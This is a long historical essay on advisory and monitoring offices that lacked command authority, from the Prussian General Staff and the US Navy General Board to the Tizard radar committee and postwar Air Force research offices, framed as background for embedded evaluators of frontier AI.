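# Monitoring staffs without command authority: from military technology offices to frontier AI

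## What a monitoring staff is and which powers it lacks

A monitoring staff is an office that follows a technology and informs leaders about it, but cannot give orders to the people who develop or use that technology. Governments, armed forces and companies have set up such offices for more than a century. An early example is the US Navy's General Board, a group of officers who began advising the Secretary of the Navy in 1900. One of the newest examples is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access to its internal systems, documents and staff. Most of these offices are small, and they depend on someone with authority to act on their reports.

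### Line command and staff

Line command, a military term, is the chain of people who can give binding orders and spend the money, and who answer for the result. In *JP 1*, a manual of joint doctrine for the US armed forces, command includes both the authority to assign missions and accountability for completing them. Commanders may delegate the authority but keep the responsibility, so they take the blame if an order goes wrong. This explains much of the friction between them and their advisers.

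A staff helps a commander reach decisions and carry them out. *JP 1* treats it as an extension of the commander, with only the authority that he delegates. Staff officers at a higher headquarters have no independent authority over the staffs below them, although those staffs normally answer their requests for information. According to *Staff Positions* (2014), an outline of military staff structure, a coordinating staff officer may advise, plan and coordinate within his own field, and the commander can give him further authority on specific matters. It also describes "directors", such as a director of logistics operations, who hold both staff and line authority, so a person's job title does not always show which kind of authority they have.

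The best-known model of a military staff is Prussian. Mombauer's *Helmuth von Moltke and the Origins of the First World War* traces the General Staff back to a group of military advisers that became part of the Prussian War Ministry during Gerhard von Scharnhorst's reforms, early in the nineteenth century. The British writer Spenser Wilkinson explained the institution in *The Brain of an Army* to a public that was debating whether to copy it. The Prussians divided a general's assistants into two groups. One handled administration and discipline. The other, the general staff, handled everything directly related to preparing for and conducting the fighting, and its officers had special training in that work.

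Helmuth von Moltke, King William I's chief of staff, drafted the orders that guided the whole army, but he had no authority of his own, and the orders went out in the king's name. The king accepted every draft Moltke gave him in the wars of 1866 and 1870–71. Wilkinson concluded that the generalship of both wars was Moltke's alone, although Moltke had never held a command. Moltke's influence depended entirely on the king's trust. He wrote to Wilkinson in 1890 that a general staff must gain the confidence of its future commander, "without which its position is untenable".

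A monitoring staff is further from command than Moltke was. Moltke drafted orders that the king had only to approve, whereas a monitoring staff drafts findings, and somebody in the line command must then decide that an order is needed, write it and see that people obey it. A monitoring staff also often works for a leader above or outside the command it watches, while an ordinary staff officer works for the commander whose forces he helps to run.

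### Six powers

Words such as "oversight" blur together six powers that an office can hold separately.

- To see. An access right lets an office examine records, sites, systems or people, and it may come from a law, an order or a contract. An office without one depends on whatever the monitored body chooses to send and on what friends pass along.
- To ask. The office can put questions and expect answers. This is weaker than seeing, because the monitored body composes the answer, and because nobody can ask about an experiment they have never heard of.
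- To report. A reporting right lets an office deliver its findings to a named leader, a legislature or the public without the monitored body's consent. Much depends on the recipient, and on redaction, the removal of passages before publication.
- To convene. The office can bring organisations together and ask them to agree.
- To delay. Some decisions need a required report, one that must exist before anybody may take the decision. Suppose a law forbids a ministry to buy a weapon in quantity until an independent tester has reported. The tester can hold up the purchase by being thorough, or merely slow. Once the report exists, the minister may buy the weapon against its advice.
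- To order. The holder can tell people to start, stop or change what they are doing, and can punish them if they refuse.

A monitoring staff has some mixture of the powers to see, ask, report, convene and delay. It never has the power to order.

The power to convene organisations and ask them to agree is formally called coordinating authority. Its holder can require consultation but, under *JP 1*, "does not have the authority to compel agreement". The directive that creates the authority must name the task to be coordinated. *JP 1* describes the arrangement as better suited to planning than to operations, which makes sense because planners usually have time to meet again. If the parties still disagree, only a superior they share can decide the matter, and that superior may choose not to.

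Of the powers a monitoring staff can hold, delay is the closest to command. If a decision requires the staff's report and the report has no deadline, the staff has something near a veto, because it can block the decision by not writing the report. A fixed deadline, or a clause that lets a minister waive the report, removes most of that leverage. The strength of a power that looks impressive in an office's founding document can therefore depend on a sub-clause about timing.

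### Regulators, intelligence agencies, auditors and programme offices

Several better-known kinds of body do work that overlaps with monitoring. One is the regulator, which can also give orders. When the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, American airlines had to stop flying it, whatever they thought of the evidence. A monitoring staff with the same evidence could only have reported that the aircraft looked unsafe.

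An intelligence agency resembles a monitoring staff more closely, because it too informs leaders and leaves the decision to them. But the US Central Intelligence Agency studies foreign governments that have not agreed to the scrutiny and try to evade it. A monitoring staff mostly works in the open, among colleagues or under an agreement, and has to keep working with the people it writes about.

Auditors compare a record with a standard. An accounting firm that signs off a company's annual accounts examines a year that has already ended, using rules that existed before it began. People who follow a fast-moving technology seldom have a finished record or a settled standard. The technology changes while they study it, and part of their job is to work out what the standard should be.

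A programme office builds the technology. The US Navy's Special Projects Office, which developed the Polaris submarine-launched missile, was responsible for a budget, contractors and a delivery date. For the purposes of this report, it was part of the line command. Such an office usually knows more about its system than any outsider and has the strongest reasons to describe it favourably.

### Why leaders create offices that cannot give orders

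The people who run a technology project usually know the most about the technology. They employ the engineers, conduct the trials and see the failures first. They also want next year's budget, have tied their careers to the project and often believe in it. A manager can slant a report without lying, by choosing which trial to describe at length and which caveat to leave for an appendix. The leader who reads the report cannot tell what is missing.

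Some evidence from Imperial Germany suggests that an advisory staff can itself become a source of unduly reassuring reports. Mombauer describes an army and a navy that competed for a limited budget and the Kaiser's favour, under a system in which open criticism would have endangered an officer's career. The two services exchanged officers in the hope of understanding each other better. One of these officers, Freiherr von Keyserlingk, was seconded from the navy to the General Staff and came to believe that the staff's judgement had suffered. He partly blamed Alfred von Schlieffen, a former chief of the staff, for repeatedly giving assurances that all was well while military conditions were getting worse. Keyserlingk's testimony should be treated with some caution, because he belonged to the rival service and his army colleagues had been criticising the navy to his face.

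A monitoring staff gives a leader who distrusts what he hears a second source of information without creating a second source of orders. Military doctrine does not let him put a second commander beside the first, because under the principle of unity of command in *JP 1*, two commanders may not exercise the same command relationship over the same force at the same time. A monitoring staff also costs little and is easy to abolish, and commands that would fight a regulator may tolerate an office they never have to obey. Another motive is that a new office lets a leader show concern without committing him to anything.

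In an 1891 letter that Wilkinson printed, Lord Roberts, then commander-in-chief in India, doubted that a powerful chief of staff on the German model would suit the British army. He allowed that such an officer might be essential where an emperor headed the army, since a monarch may lack the skill or time to command and can take advice without difficulty. But Britain could choose a professional soldier as its commander-in-chief, and Roberts asked why a chief of staff good enough to keep a commander from making mistakes should not be given the command. He had once served as that kind of chief of staff and found it "not a pleasant position". He thought the arrangement might make an incapable professional commander more obstinate, and that a capable one would resent anything that looked like interference.

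His argument is strong for a chief of staff, who produces a plan that somebody must execute, but weaker for a monitor. Monitors put in charge of the programme would acquire its budget, a reputation to protect and the optimism that made the leader want a separate account of it. But his warning about resentment applies fully to monitors, because they criticise work that other people must answer for and bear no responsibility if their own advice turns out badly.

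### The AI terms

In an AI company, the line command is the executives and research managers who allocate computing power, start and stop training, and approve releases. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model at the frontier one year may be unremarkable the next.

A training run produces a model or improves an existing one. Engineers feed the model large amounts of data or practice tasks on specialised chips, and at each step software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. A large run can take weeks or months. The usual measure of a run's size is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it uses.

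During a training run, engineers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, so they can resume after a fault or compare earlier and later versions. An evaluator can test a checkpoint while the run continues. The results apply only to that copy, since further training may add abilities or change behaviour.

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model in its own work, such as writing software or helping with research, often before the public can use it. A model may therefore do consequential work inside a company before any customer, journalist or government tester has used it. If a monitor gets access only on the day of public release, the company will already have made many of the decisions the monitor would want to know about.

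### Three questions for every case

The same three questions apply to a naval board and a team of AI evaluators: what the office could see, whom it could tell, and what happened when a command disagreed. The Prussian General Staff, although it was never a pure monitoring staff, shows why each question needs a separate answer.

For years its chief was told less than his title suggests. Mombauer quotes a letter in which Moltke complained that officials sometimes demanded his opinion suddenly on the most important matters, and at other times did not tell him about decisions they had already made. He kept himself informed through private letters, which could substitute for a right of access only as long as his correspondents kept writing.

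The chief of staff also could not speak directly to the king. The staff's suggestions had to go through the War Ministry, and the Minister of War was the chief's superior. The chief gained a permanent right of direct access to the monarch only after the victories of 1866 and 1870–71. By then the Chancellor, the Minister of War and the generals commanding the army corps had the same right, and Kaiser Wilhelm II gave it to still more people. Access did not guarantee private audiences. According to one later account in Mombauer, Schlieffen never met the Kaiser alone, because the Minister of War and the head of the Military Cabinet, which handled appointments, were always in the room. Schlieffen's predecessor, Count Alfred von Waldersee, was the Kaiser's friend and did get private audiences.

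The General Staff had more power to settle disagreements during the war of 1866 than in peacetime. For that war, Moltke obtained authority to give orders directly to the troops, and merely informed the Minister of War of what he had ordered. Because he had this authority, his success in the war is poor evidence for what an adviser can achieve without it. In peacetime the General Staff could still only tell the Minister of War what forces it needed, and the minister decided which increases to request from parliament. The corps commanders trained the troops and largely determined how the army would fight.

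As chief, Waldersee had excellent access to the Kaiser but no command. He used their friendship to help install a more compliant Minister of War, and he tried to reduce the ministry to an administrative office. Then he criticised the Kaiser's performance at the army manoeuvres, and the Kaiser removed him as chief and gave him command of an army corps. Mombauer also points to Waldersee's political ambitions, which had begun to look threatening, so the criticism may have been the occasion for his removal more than its cause.

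## Navy, Army and British advisory offices, 1900 to 1945

### The US Navy's General Board

American naval officers who admired the Prussian General Staff asked for a general staff of their own for about twenty years, but in 1900 they got an advisory board instead. The historian Kuehn recounts in *The Martial Spirit—Naval Style* that Secretary of the Navy John D. Long had appointed a temporary board of officers to advise him during the war with Spain in 1898 and abolished it when the fighting ended. Long then asked Captain Henry C. Taylor, a leading reformer, to make the case for a permanent body.

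Taylor wanted the Chief of the Bureau of Navigation to act as chief of a general staff, with the Naval War College and the Office of Naval Intelligence under him. A larger board, including the Navy's most senior officer, would review the staff's war plans once a year. Long set up a board much like this one, telling Taylor that it was an experiment, but left out the general staff because he feared that its chief would gain direct access to the President. The Board also gave Long a post for Admiral George Dewey, who had won the Battle of Manila Bay and held his rank for life. As the Board's president, Dewey had no authority over the fleet or over the bureaus, which designed, built and supplied its ships. The Board drafted advice for the Secretary on subjects he chose.

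*Establishment of the General Board* (Long, 1900) gave the Board nine seats and required it to meet at least once a month, but gave it no right to demand papers from the bureaus. The Chief of the Bureau of Navigation kept the war plans, told the college and the intelligence office what information the Board needed, and presided when Dewey was away. The Board therefore depended on the head of one of the bureaus for much of its information.

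In a comment published with his memorandum (U.S. Naval Institute, 1900), Taylor doubted that this form would be permanent and expected the Navy's "reactionary element" to affect its development. The Board lasted until 1951. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, it had considerable influence without statutory backing, particularly under Dewey, who presided until 1917.

The Board of Construction, an older body with the same legal weakness as the General Board, did worse, according to the chapter *Bureau of Ships* in Furer's *Administration of the Navy Department in World War II* (1959). The Secretary of the Navy set it up in 1890, with bureau chiefs as members, to deal with their disputes over shipbuilding. It fell out of use after twenty years because the Secretary had no duty to refer anything to it and most of the bureaus had little to gain by raising their problems there.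 By contrast, most members of the General Board had no bureau to defend, and many of the later ones were senior admirals near the end of their careers.

The General Board also gained a regular role in ship design. By 1940, designers prepared studies of possible ships for the Board, sometimes as many as fifty when a new type differed radically from the old one. The Board held hearings with representatives of the bureaus and of the Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's senior officer. The Board and the Chief agreed on what the ship should be able to do, and the Board then wrote a directive that fixed its military characteristics. The designers then worked out the hull's shape, towed a model in a tank to estimate the engine power needed, and calculated stresses and stability. The Secretary gave final approval. The bureaus handled the contracts and the thousands of working plans that the shipyards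 built from.

### The overweight destroyer

The Board's directive could control little after this early stage, as a 1939 dispute over the destroyer *Anderson* shows. The Bureau of Construction and Repair was responsible for the design and stability of the whole ship, but the Bureau of Engineering supplied the machinery and the Bureau of Ordnance the guns and armour. Engineering had chosen boilers that ran at higher pressures and temperatures than before. The Navy's inspection board argued with Engineering over whether this was wise, and nobody was certain how much the new machinery would weigh.

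In April 1939 the Navy put the *Anderson* through an inclining experiment, a test of how strongly a ship resists tipping. The crew moves a known weight *w* a distance *d* across the deck and measures the angle θ by which the ship heels. For a ship of weight Δ, the metacentric height, the usual measure of stability at small angles, is *GM* = *wd* / (Δ tan θ). The smaller the *GM*, the further a given weight tips the ship. The experiment showed that the *Anderson* was about 150 tons heavier than the firm that drew her plans had estimated, and that her metacentric height was considerably below that of earlier destroyers. A second experiment confirmed the result. Ordnance accounted for about 9 tons of the excess, and the other two bureaus accounted for the rest in almost equal shares.

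The remedy was fairly simple, since the Navy could accept a heavier ship than it had planned. But newspapers took up the story, and Secretary Charles Edison mainly blamed Construction and Repair. Its chief accepted responsibility for the design, but replied that his bureau relied on the good faith of the other bureaus to keep to the weights they had estimated, and had no power to enforce those figures. To do so, it would have had to supervise their drawings as they made them. Apart from taking the blame, the bureau was therefore in much the same position towards the others as a monitoring staff, even though it had its own engineers and budget.

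The General Board's procedure did not resolve the worst friction between the bureaus either. It set out what a ship should do before the detailed drawings existed, and that friction arose later, while the bureaus were producing and approving the drawings.

Edison first blamed clashing personalities and later the organisation. In August he ordered the two shipbuilding bureaus to combine their design divisions. When their chiefs could not agree how, he appointed a special board. It recommended merging the bureaus completely, and he began the merger the next day. Congress was considering a proposal to merge all the technical bureaus. The General Board advised it to keep the bureau system and merge only these two, as the Bureau of Ships, and Congress did so in June 1940. This is weak evidence of the General Board's influence, because Edison had already started the merger and almost the whole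 department supported it.

The Board lost standing as the office of the Chief of Naval Operations grew. An article in Global Security Review, adapted from Kuehn's later book on the Board, describes the Board's role as muted during the "Revolt of the Admirals", the Navy's public conflict with civilian leaders in 1949. The Board had been the centre of several smaller revolts, but the Chief of Naval Operations' office led this one.

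### The Tizard committee and radar

The British case began in 1934, when A. P. Rowe, a scientist at the Air Ministry, looked for everything the ministry had on air defence research. According to Bournemouth University's *Radar Recollections*, he found 53 files, most of them about barrage balloons or acoustic mirrors, which concentrated the sound of distant engines. Rowe warned his director, H. E. Wimperis, that Britain would probably lose a war that started within ten years unless scientists found a new way to help. Within five months Wimperis had arranged for a Committee for the Scientific Survey of Air Defence.

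Its chairman was Henry Tizard, a chemist with long experience of aviation research. The members included Wimperis and two university scientists, the physiologist A. V. Hill and the physicist Patrick Blackett. Rowe was the secretary. The committee's terms of reference, as given in *Radar Personalities*, were to consider how recent scientific and technical advances could strengthen the existing defences against aircraft. It had no laboratory and commanded nobody. It worked through the Air Ministry and, according to the group blog Chicago Boyz, reported to a higher committee under Lord Swinton, the Air Minister.

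Wimperis had asked Robert Watson-Watt, who ran a government radio research station, whether a radio beam could disable a pilot. Watson-Watt's assistant Arnold Wilkins calculated that it could not, but that an aircraft would reflect enough radio energy for a receiver to detect it. The station already measured the height of the ionosphere, the electrically charged upper atmosphere, by sending up radio pulses and timing their return on a cathode-ray screen. The same method gives the distance to an aircraft. A pulse that travels at the speed of light *c* and returns after time *t* has reflected off something *ct*/2 away, so an echo after a thousandth of a second comes from about 150 kilometres away. The committee took up the idea at once, a trial near Daventry in February 1935 succeeded, and the Air Ministry paid for development.

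Others invented radar, but the committee kept asking what would follow if it worked. In February 1936 it considered Watson-Watt's prediction that success in fair weather would drive an enemy to attack at night or through cloud. Watson-Watt's team then started work on sets that aircraft could carry. Tizard also pressed for trials at Biggin Hill, an airfield south of London, where the Royal Air Force practised directing fighters towards incoming bombers. He suggested a rule that controllers could apply by eye. They imagined a line between the fighter and the bomber, and sent the fighter at the same angle to this line as the bomber's course. If both flew at the same speed, their tracks met at the tip of an isosceles triangle. Controllers could correct the fighter's course whenever the bomber turned.

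### Tizard, Lindemann and Snow

Frederick Lindemann, an Oxford physicist, was a close friend of Winston Churchill. Churchill held no ministerial office in 1935 but sat on Swinton's committee. Chicago Boyz reports that he insisted on a place for Lindemann on Tizard's committee. Lindemann argued for other priorities, including infrared detection and small mines dropped by parachute in the path of bombers.

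Lindemann also took his objections outside the committee. In a letter among Churchill's papers (*Lindemann clashes with the Air Defence Research Committee*), Tizard complained that Lindemann's criticisms had led Churchill to attack the committee in writing without first asking for Tizard's views. When Tizard answered, Churchill raised further criticisms, which Tizard presumed also came from Lindemann. Tizard wrote that he did not object to conversations between the two men if they produced fresh ideas. Lindemann would not argue in committee and follow its professional conventions, as his colleagues expected members to do.

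The committee could not remove Lindemann. Hill and Blackett resigned in 1936, and Swinton, a minister, then settled the quarrel by re-forming the committee without him. But its members' position still depended on who was in power. When Churchill became Prime Minister in 1940, Lindemann was his personal scientific adviser, and Tizard soon lost most of his influence.

The novelist and former civil servant C. P. Snow made the story famous in lectures at Harvard in 1960. He thought Tizard's committee succeeded partly because it had one clear objective and was close to the people who could act. He also thought such a committee needed at least the power to inspect and follow up what became of its advice. He contrasted this arrangement with a single scientist who has influence with a leader and whose advice nobody else can check. The Times' *Scientists at war* (1961) took up the dispute the following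 spring.

Later historians have given more weight to Watson-Watt's engineers and to Hugh Dowding, the air marshal who controlled the RAF's research spending and later led Fighter Command. Without them, good advice would have produced no radar stations. The committee's history is also evidence against an explanation based mainly on its form. Its remit and place in government hardly changed between 1935 and 1937, yet it worked well, broke down after Lindemann joined and recovered after he left. Its membership and patrons must therefore have mattered a great deal. Snow's account of Lindemann's part in radar is better supported. A letter published in American Heritage's *Whose Radar* called Lindemann "more critic than champion" of radar, in reply to a biographer who had presented it as Lindemann's great mission.

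### The Navy's Coordinator of Research and Development

In August 1940, Tizard led a technical mission to Washington that brought the Americans the cavity magnetron, which made short-wavelength radar practical. The mission first dealt with the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), a civilian body that President Franklin Roosevelt had created that June under the engineer Vannevar Bush. The US Navy had no settled way of working with the NDRC's scientists, and an incident that winter brought the problem to its Secretary's attention.

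German submarines were sinking large numbers of British merchant ships, and the Navy asked the National Academy of Sciences whether American weapons and methods could cope with them. On 31 January 1941 the Academy's committee delivered its report to Rear Admiral Harold Bowen, the Secretary's technical aide and director of the Naval Research Laboratory. After a month without an answer, the Academy's president, Frank Jewett, urged the Navy to show the report to Secretary Frank Knox. Bowen forwarded it on 17 March with comments that mostly opposed its recommendations. He attributed the proposal for an agency to pressure from well-known scientists and wanted any such agency placed under his laboratory.

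The Bird Dogs' *The Evolution of the Office of Naval Research* describes Bowen's earlier plan to concentrate the Navy's research in his laboratory and give the laboratory the rank of a bureau. The General Board recommended instead that each bureau keep its own research and that the Chief of Naval Operations take charge of research policy and the laboratory. Knox turned to Jerome Hunsaker, an aeronautical engineer who chaired the government's civilian aviation research committee, and on his advice issued General Order 150 on 12 July 1941. The order put the laboratory under the Bureau of Ships and created a Coordinator of Research and Development in the Secretary's own office, a post that Hunsaker was the first to hold.

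The Coordinator advised the Secretary, passed information about outside research to the bureaus and chaired a board that included their representatives. The order did not oblige the bureaus to tell him about their own research, and every later attempt to add that duty failed. He asked for reports of naval battles so that scientists could learn how their equipment behaved in combat. The Navy refused because the reports contained tactical information. It promised abstracts instead but had no staff to write them. Much of the material reached him indirectly, sometimes through the War Department.

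Hunsaker decided to accept what authority he could get and rely on persuasion, since campaigning for more would take time. Knox's order had required a civilian scientist in the post, to reassure other scientists. Hunsaker found that the Navy needed more reassurance than the scientists did, and in December 1941 Rear Admiral Julius Furer replaced him.

Both of the detailed insider accounts are sympathetic to the office. One is by Furer, who later wrote the Navy's administrative history of the war, and the other is by the "bird dogs", the young reserve officers, most of them with technical training, whom Hunsaker had recruited. He had them investigate a problem and write a short memorandum, then showed it to bureau chiefs as proof that even novices could see the answer. When an officer loudly obstructed a project, a bird dog would take out a notebook and ask him to repeat his statement for the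 Coordinator. The bird dogs report that this "worked wonders". The tactic depended on the officer believing that the Secretary might hear what he had said.

Most of the work was more routine. Each member of the planning section dealt with particular bureaus and NDRC divisions, so scientists knew whom to call. The office held conferences to start projects and clear obstacles, and within a day it sent out minutes recording who had to take the next step. It also posted naval officers to civilian laboratories. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology's first microwave radar for ships had performed poorly at sea, but such problems nearly disappeared once officers in the laboratory could tell scientists about salt water, gunfire shock and spare parts. A few of these officers tried to tell scientists how to do their research, and the Coordinator had to make changes.

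The office ran no research of its own because it believed scientists would speak more freely to someone who was not competing with them. It did have some influence over money, since its deputy, Captain Lybrand Smith, was a full member of the NDRC and had the same say as the other members over its projects and spending. The office backed rockets at the NDRC even though many naval officers doubted their value, and rockets became important in Pacific landings. That success was partly due to Smith's vote on the NDRC's budget, a power the Coordinator did not have over budgets inside the Navy.

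Its intelligence unit offers a better example of monitoring. Staff suspected that Germany would develop a torpedo that steered itself towards its target, but they did not know what signal it would follow. In February 1943 a captured submariner mentioned tests of a new torpedo in the Baltic. The unit searched 368 reports of ship sinkings for unusual torpedo tracks and found seven. In June another prisoner described a mechanism that suggested the torpedo followed sound, and the office began work with a naval laboratory on noisemakers that ships could tow as decoys.

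The unit was right about the weapon but may have misread some of the clues. It gave particular weight to the accounts of survivors of the *Robert E. Lee*, who had seen what looked like a shark turn sharply towards their ship. But a submarine sank that ship in July 1942, before German crews are known to have used acoustic torpedoes in action. The claim that countermeasures were ready in time also needs qualifying, since German submarines used the new torpedo against Atlantic convoys as early as September 1943.

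The office achieved much less when it asked for authority. In September 1943 Furer proposed to widen his coordinating powers slightly, without asking for money, and to move the Naval Research Laboratory back to the Secretary's office. The bureaus protested that this would invade their "cognizance", the Navy's word for jurisdiction. Admiral Ernest King, who commanded the fleet, did not want a stronger Secretary's office, and the proposal failed. In October 1944 Furer recommended an assistant secretary for research to James Forrestal, who had succeeded Knox. Forrestal received the idea coldly, and eight days later he put Bowen in charge of a new patents office. In May 1945 a larger research office under Bowen absorbed the Coordinator's office, and Bowen, whose ambitions had helped to create Furer's post, replaced him.

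### Bush's joint committee and the Army's New Developments Division

General Order 150 also did not provide for telling civilian scientists about strategic plans, so they could not easily judge which devices a future campaign would need. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the armed services, set up a Joint Committee on New Weapons and Equipment, largely on the Coordinator's recommendation. Bush became its chairman on 4 May 1942.

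Bush already directed the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which included the NDRC and received about $352 million in appropriations during the war. As chairman of the joint committee, he could learn what the services wanted and tell their chiefs what science might provide, and he could start the work through his research office. His position was much stronger than the Coordinator's because he also ran that office. The joint committee could only make recommendations, and Bush could not order a general to adopt a weapon.

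A successful prototype was of little use to troops by itself. The Army still had to buy the weapon in quantity, write manuals, train crews, ship ammunition and spare parts, and persuade a commander overseas to make room for it. From March 1942, two large commands at home controlled most of these steps for ground weapons. The Army Service Forces supervised the technical branches that developed and bought equipment, and the Army Ground Forces trained the troops and had considerable influence over what equipment they received.

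Bush and Secretary of War Henry Stimson wanted someone at Army headquarters to follow new weapons through every stage, because delays could arise where no single command felt responsible. Stimson had a direct link with the scientists through his assistant Harvey Bundy, who sat on the advisory council of Bush's office. In October 1943 the War Department created the New Developments Division as part of its special staff, a group of headquarters offices that each dealt with one subject.

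The division conflicted with a recent reform. In 1942 the War Department had moved nearly all its special staff agencies into the Army Service Forces, its supply command, partly to keep headquarters small and limit it to planning. The supply command already supervised weapons development, and it saw a new office to monitor that work as a second supervisor. The ground command, under General Lesley McNair, asked for proof that troops in battle needed an item and could rely on it, since every untested weapon meant more training and more repairs. A unit that receives an unreliable weapon mid-campaign has good reason to prefer the old one, though scientists tended to see the command's caution as obstruction.

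The division's officers carried news of available equipment to the theatres, the regions where American forces were fighting, and brought back requests and complaints. This helped bring laboratories and users into closer contact, but it is hard to credit the division with the arrival of any particular weapon, because civilian laboratories or the technical branches had developed the equipment, other commands bought and shipped it, and the theatre commanders decided whether to use it. The division kept its place at headquarters. In 1945 its head, Brigadier General William Borden, appeared before a House committee with Bush and Jewett.

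### Comparing access, channels and outcomes

| Office | Access | Channel | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Board | Hearings with the bureaus, but no general right to their papers | Secretary of the Navy | Set ship characteristics, but did not control detailed design |
| Tizard committee | Through the Air Ministry officials who belonged to it | Air Ministry and Swinton's committee | Promoted radar and trials of its use; Swinton re-formed it after the quarrel with Lindemann |
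| Coordinator | Personal contacts; no duty on bureaus to report | Secretary of the Navy | Placed more than 800 Navy projects with the NDRC, but failed to gain more authority |
| Joint weapons committee | Bush's research office and the services' plans | Joint Chiefs of Staff | Connected scientists with military planning |
| New Developments Division | Army headquarters and visits to theatres | War Department leadership | Helped new equipment reach users, with a share that is hard to measure |

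These offices got much of their access through personal relations, and they had the best access where they had something to offer. The Navy's bureaus refused to be required to report their research to the Coordinator, but they brought him projects that civilian scientists could take on, often paid for by another agency. The fleet's headquarters withheld its battle reports from him, and he had nothing comparable to offer in return for them.

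A direct channel to a minister helped only while that minister wanted to use it. Knox created the Coordinator's office to bypass Bowen, and Forrestal abolished it in Bowen's favour. Swinton protected Tizard in 1936, but under Churchill, Lindemann had the privileged channel. The General Board outlasted them all, perhaps because the Navy's ship design procedure required its participation whoever was Secretary.

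## Coordinating offices and their conflicts with commands, 1945 to 1958

When the war ended, the United States began to close the temporary civilian bodies that had developed many of its new weapons. The armed services, Congress and the Secretary of Defense then set up a series of offices to coordinate peacetime work on aircraft, missiles and atomic weapons. Most of these offices could not give orders to the people doing the work, and several closed within a few years. The cases only partly support the conclusion that a coordinating office must gain authority or disappear.

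### LeMay's research office and Air Materiel Command

In September 1944 General Henry "Hap" Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces, asked the aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán to plan air research for the next twenty years or more. Von Kármán's group finished a 33-volume study in December 1945. Baucom (1976), in *Air Force Images of Research and Development and Their Reflections*, points to a passage in which von Kármán compared two ways of managing the laboratories and saw trouble in both. Moving them all into one new section of the Air Staff, the headquarters in Washington, would be extremely difficult, he thought. A central agency that merely supervised them "would have a hard task introducing new ideas" into so many scattered sections and commands.

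Arnold's headquarters chose something close to the supervising agency. A regulation of 10 January 1946 established a Deputy Chief of Air Staff for Research and Development to "direct and supervise" research, development and testing. The deputy would also prepare and defend the research budget and advise the commanding general. Major General Curtis LeMay, who had led bombing campaigns against Germany and Japan, had taken the job in late 1945. He said he knew little about research. He had expected to run the laboratories at Wright Field in Ohio while another general did the staff work in Washington, and he still thought of himself as a field commander.

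The laboratories belonged to the Air Technical Service Command, soon renamed Air Materiel Command, which also bought, stored and repaired equipment. Five weeks after the regulation on LeMay's post, another one put a Technical Committee inside this command to review every new research project before work began. Although LeMay's regulation used the language of command, the committee sent the largest projects for approval to the Assistant Chief of Air Staff for Materiel and Supply in Washington, not to LeMay. The Assistant Chief also received the committee's agendas, minutes and recommendations to put unfinished equipment into limited production. The head of the command at Wright Field remained responsible for starting or proposing projects.

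LeMay tried to bring research and operational officers together so that each group would know what the other needed or could offer. According to Tubbs, in *Establishing Air Research and Development Command*, other officers resisted the idea, and a single office could not manage work in so many places. But Tubbs credits LeMay and Arnold with starting a project, under contract with Douglas Aircraft, to study intercontinental warfare. It later became the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. It probably helped that the project needed a contractor and some money, but very little cooperation from Wright Field.

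The timing was also bad. The Army Air Forces shrank from about 2.25 million people when Japan surrendered to 303,000 in May 1947. The number of effective combat groups, the main fighting units, fell from 218 to two by December 1946. With so few units ready to fight, generals had urgent uses for every officer and dollar. Baucom gives these pressures some weight, but gives more to an older habit of thought. The Army was organised on the view that the main functions of a fighting force were operations, personnel and supply, and officers regarded research as part of supply.

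The United States Air Force became a separate service in September 1947, and its leaders wanted to cut the number of offices reporting directly to the Chief of Staff from thirteen to seven. On 10 October they turned the research office into a directorate under the Deputy Chief of Staff for Materiel. LeMay left that autumn to command the American air forces in Europe. By the end of October, research had also lost its seat on the Aircraft and Weapons Board, which chose the types of aircraft and weapons the service would develop and buy.

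Baucom found that officers drew opposite lessons from this failure. Those who preferred the old arrangement thought the research office had violated sound principles of military organisation, although their own resistance had contributed to its failure. Reformers thought the changes had been superficial. The reformers had the better case, because the Air Force never tried an office with the powers that LeMay's regulation described. The regulation on the Technical Committee had given the most useful of those powers to the materiel staff.

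### The Ridenour report of 1949

Some officers wanted to give research more prominence instead. In the same month as the demotion, the Air Force's Assistant for Atomic Energy recommended a deputy chief for development and a separate development command. Nothing came of the recommendation. General Hoyt Vandenberg, who became Chief of Staff in April 1948, turned down two further proposals to raise the standing of research, but in April 1949 he asked the Scientific Advisory Board to review the whole subject. The board, a permanent version of von Kármán's wartime group, had first met in June 1946 as part of LeMay's office.

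By then the research staff had specific grievances. Brigadier General Donald Putt, one of the most outspoken reformers, told the board in July that the Air Force's comptroller had taken 1,500 positions from research to cover repairs and utilities. He later said the service had also taken people from research to fill overseas posts after the war. Many specialists refused to go, and the Air Force lost several hundred highly trained technical officers. A research directorate inside the materiel staff could protest such decisions, but it was now one level further from the Chief of Staff.

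Von Kármán gave the review to a committee under the physicist Louis Ridenour, which reported on 21 September 1949. The committee observed that the Air Force put everything from basic research to spare parts and maintenance under the heading of materiel. It argued that the service was "no longer merely a combat arm" and had to become competent in research to be self-sufficient. It recommended a research command independent of Air Materiel Command and a new deputy chief of staff in Washington.

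Vandenberg wanted a military opinion as well as a civilian one, so he asked the Air University, the service's college system, to study the same question. Its committee agreed with Ridenour in November. Putt, who had been campaigning for reform, was a member of the committee, so its opinion was less independent than it looked. Resistance continued, and the inspector general of Air Materiel Command questioned whether research was important enough to have its own command. According to a briefing for a staff meeting on 3 January 1950, the other deputies opposed a deputy for research, partly because they believed that technology served operations and logistics and was not their equal.

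The reformers won three weeks later, on 23 January, when the Vice Chief of Staff, Muir Fairchild, announced a Deputy Chief of Staff for Development and an Air Research and Development Command. Arnold had sent von Kármán's study to Fairchild and other generals in 1946. The change was slow to take effect, and the Air Force Test Center's *Air Research and Development Command Established* dates the command from 2 April 1951.

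The reform split LeMay's old job between a new deputy, who planned and advised in Washington, and a new command, which took over laboratories, people and contracts. The Air Force had given research more authority by making it part of the line command, but it had not found a way for a small headquarters office to supervise laboratories that another general ran.

### The Research and Development Board

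The same problem existed between the services. The National Security Act of 1947 placed the Army, Navy and Air Force under a Secretary of Defense, but Congress took the Navy's advice and gave him little executive control over them. The Act also created a Research and Development Board, which reported to him. Its first chairman was Vannevar Bush, who had run the wartime research office, and each service supplied two of the other members. Officers and civilian scientists sat on its committees and panels, which covered fields such as electronics and guided missiles.

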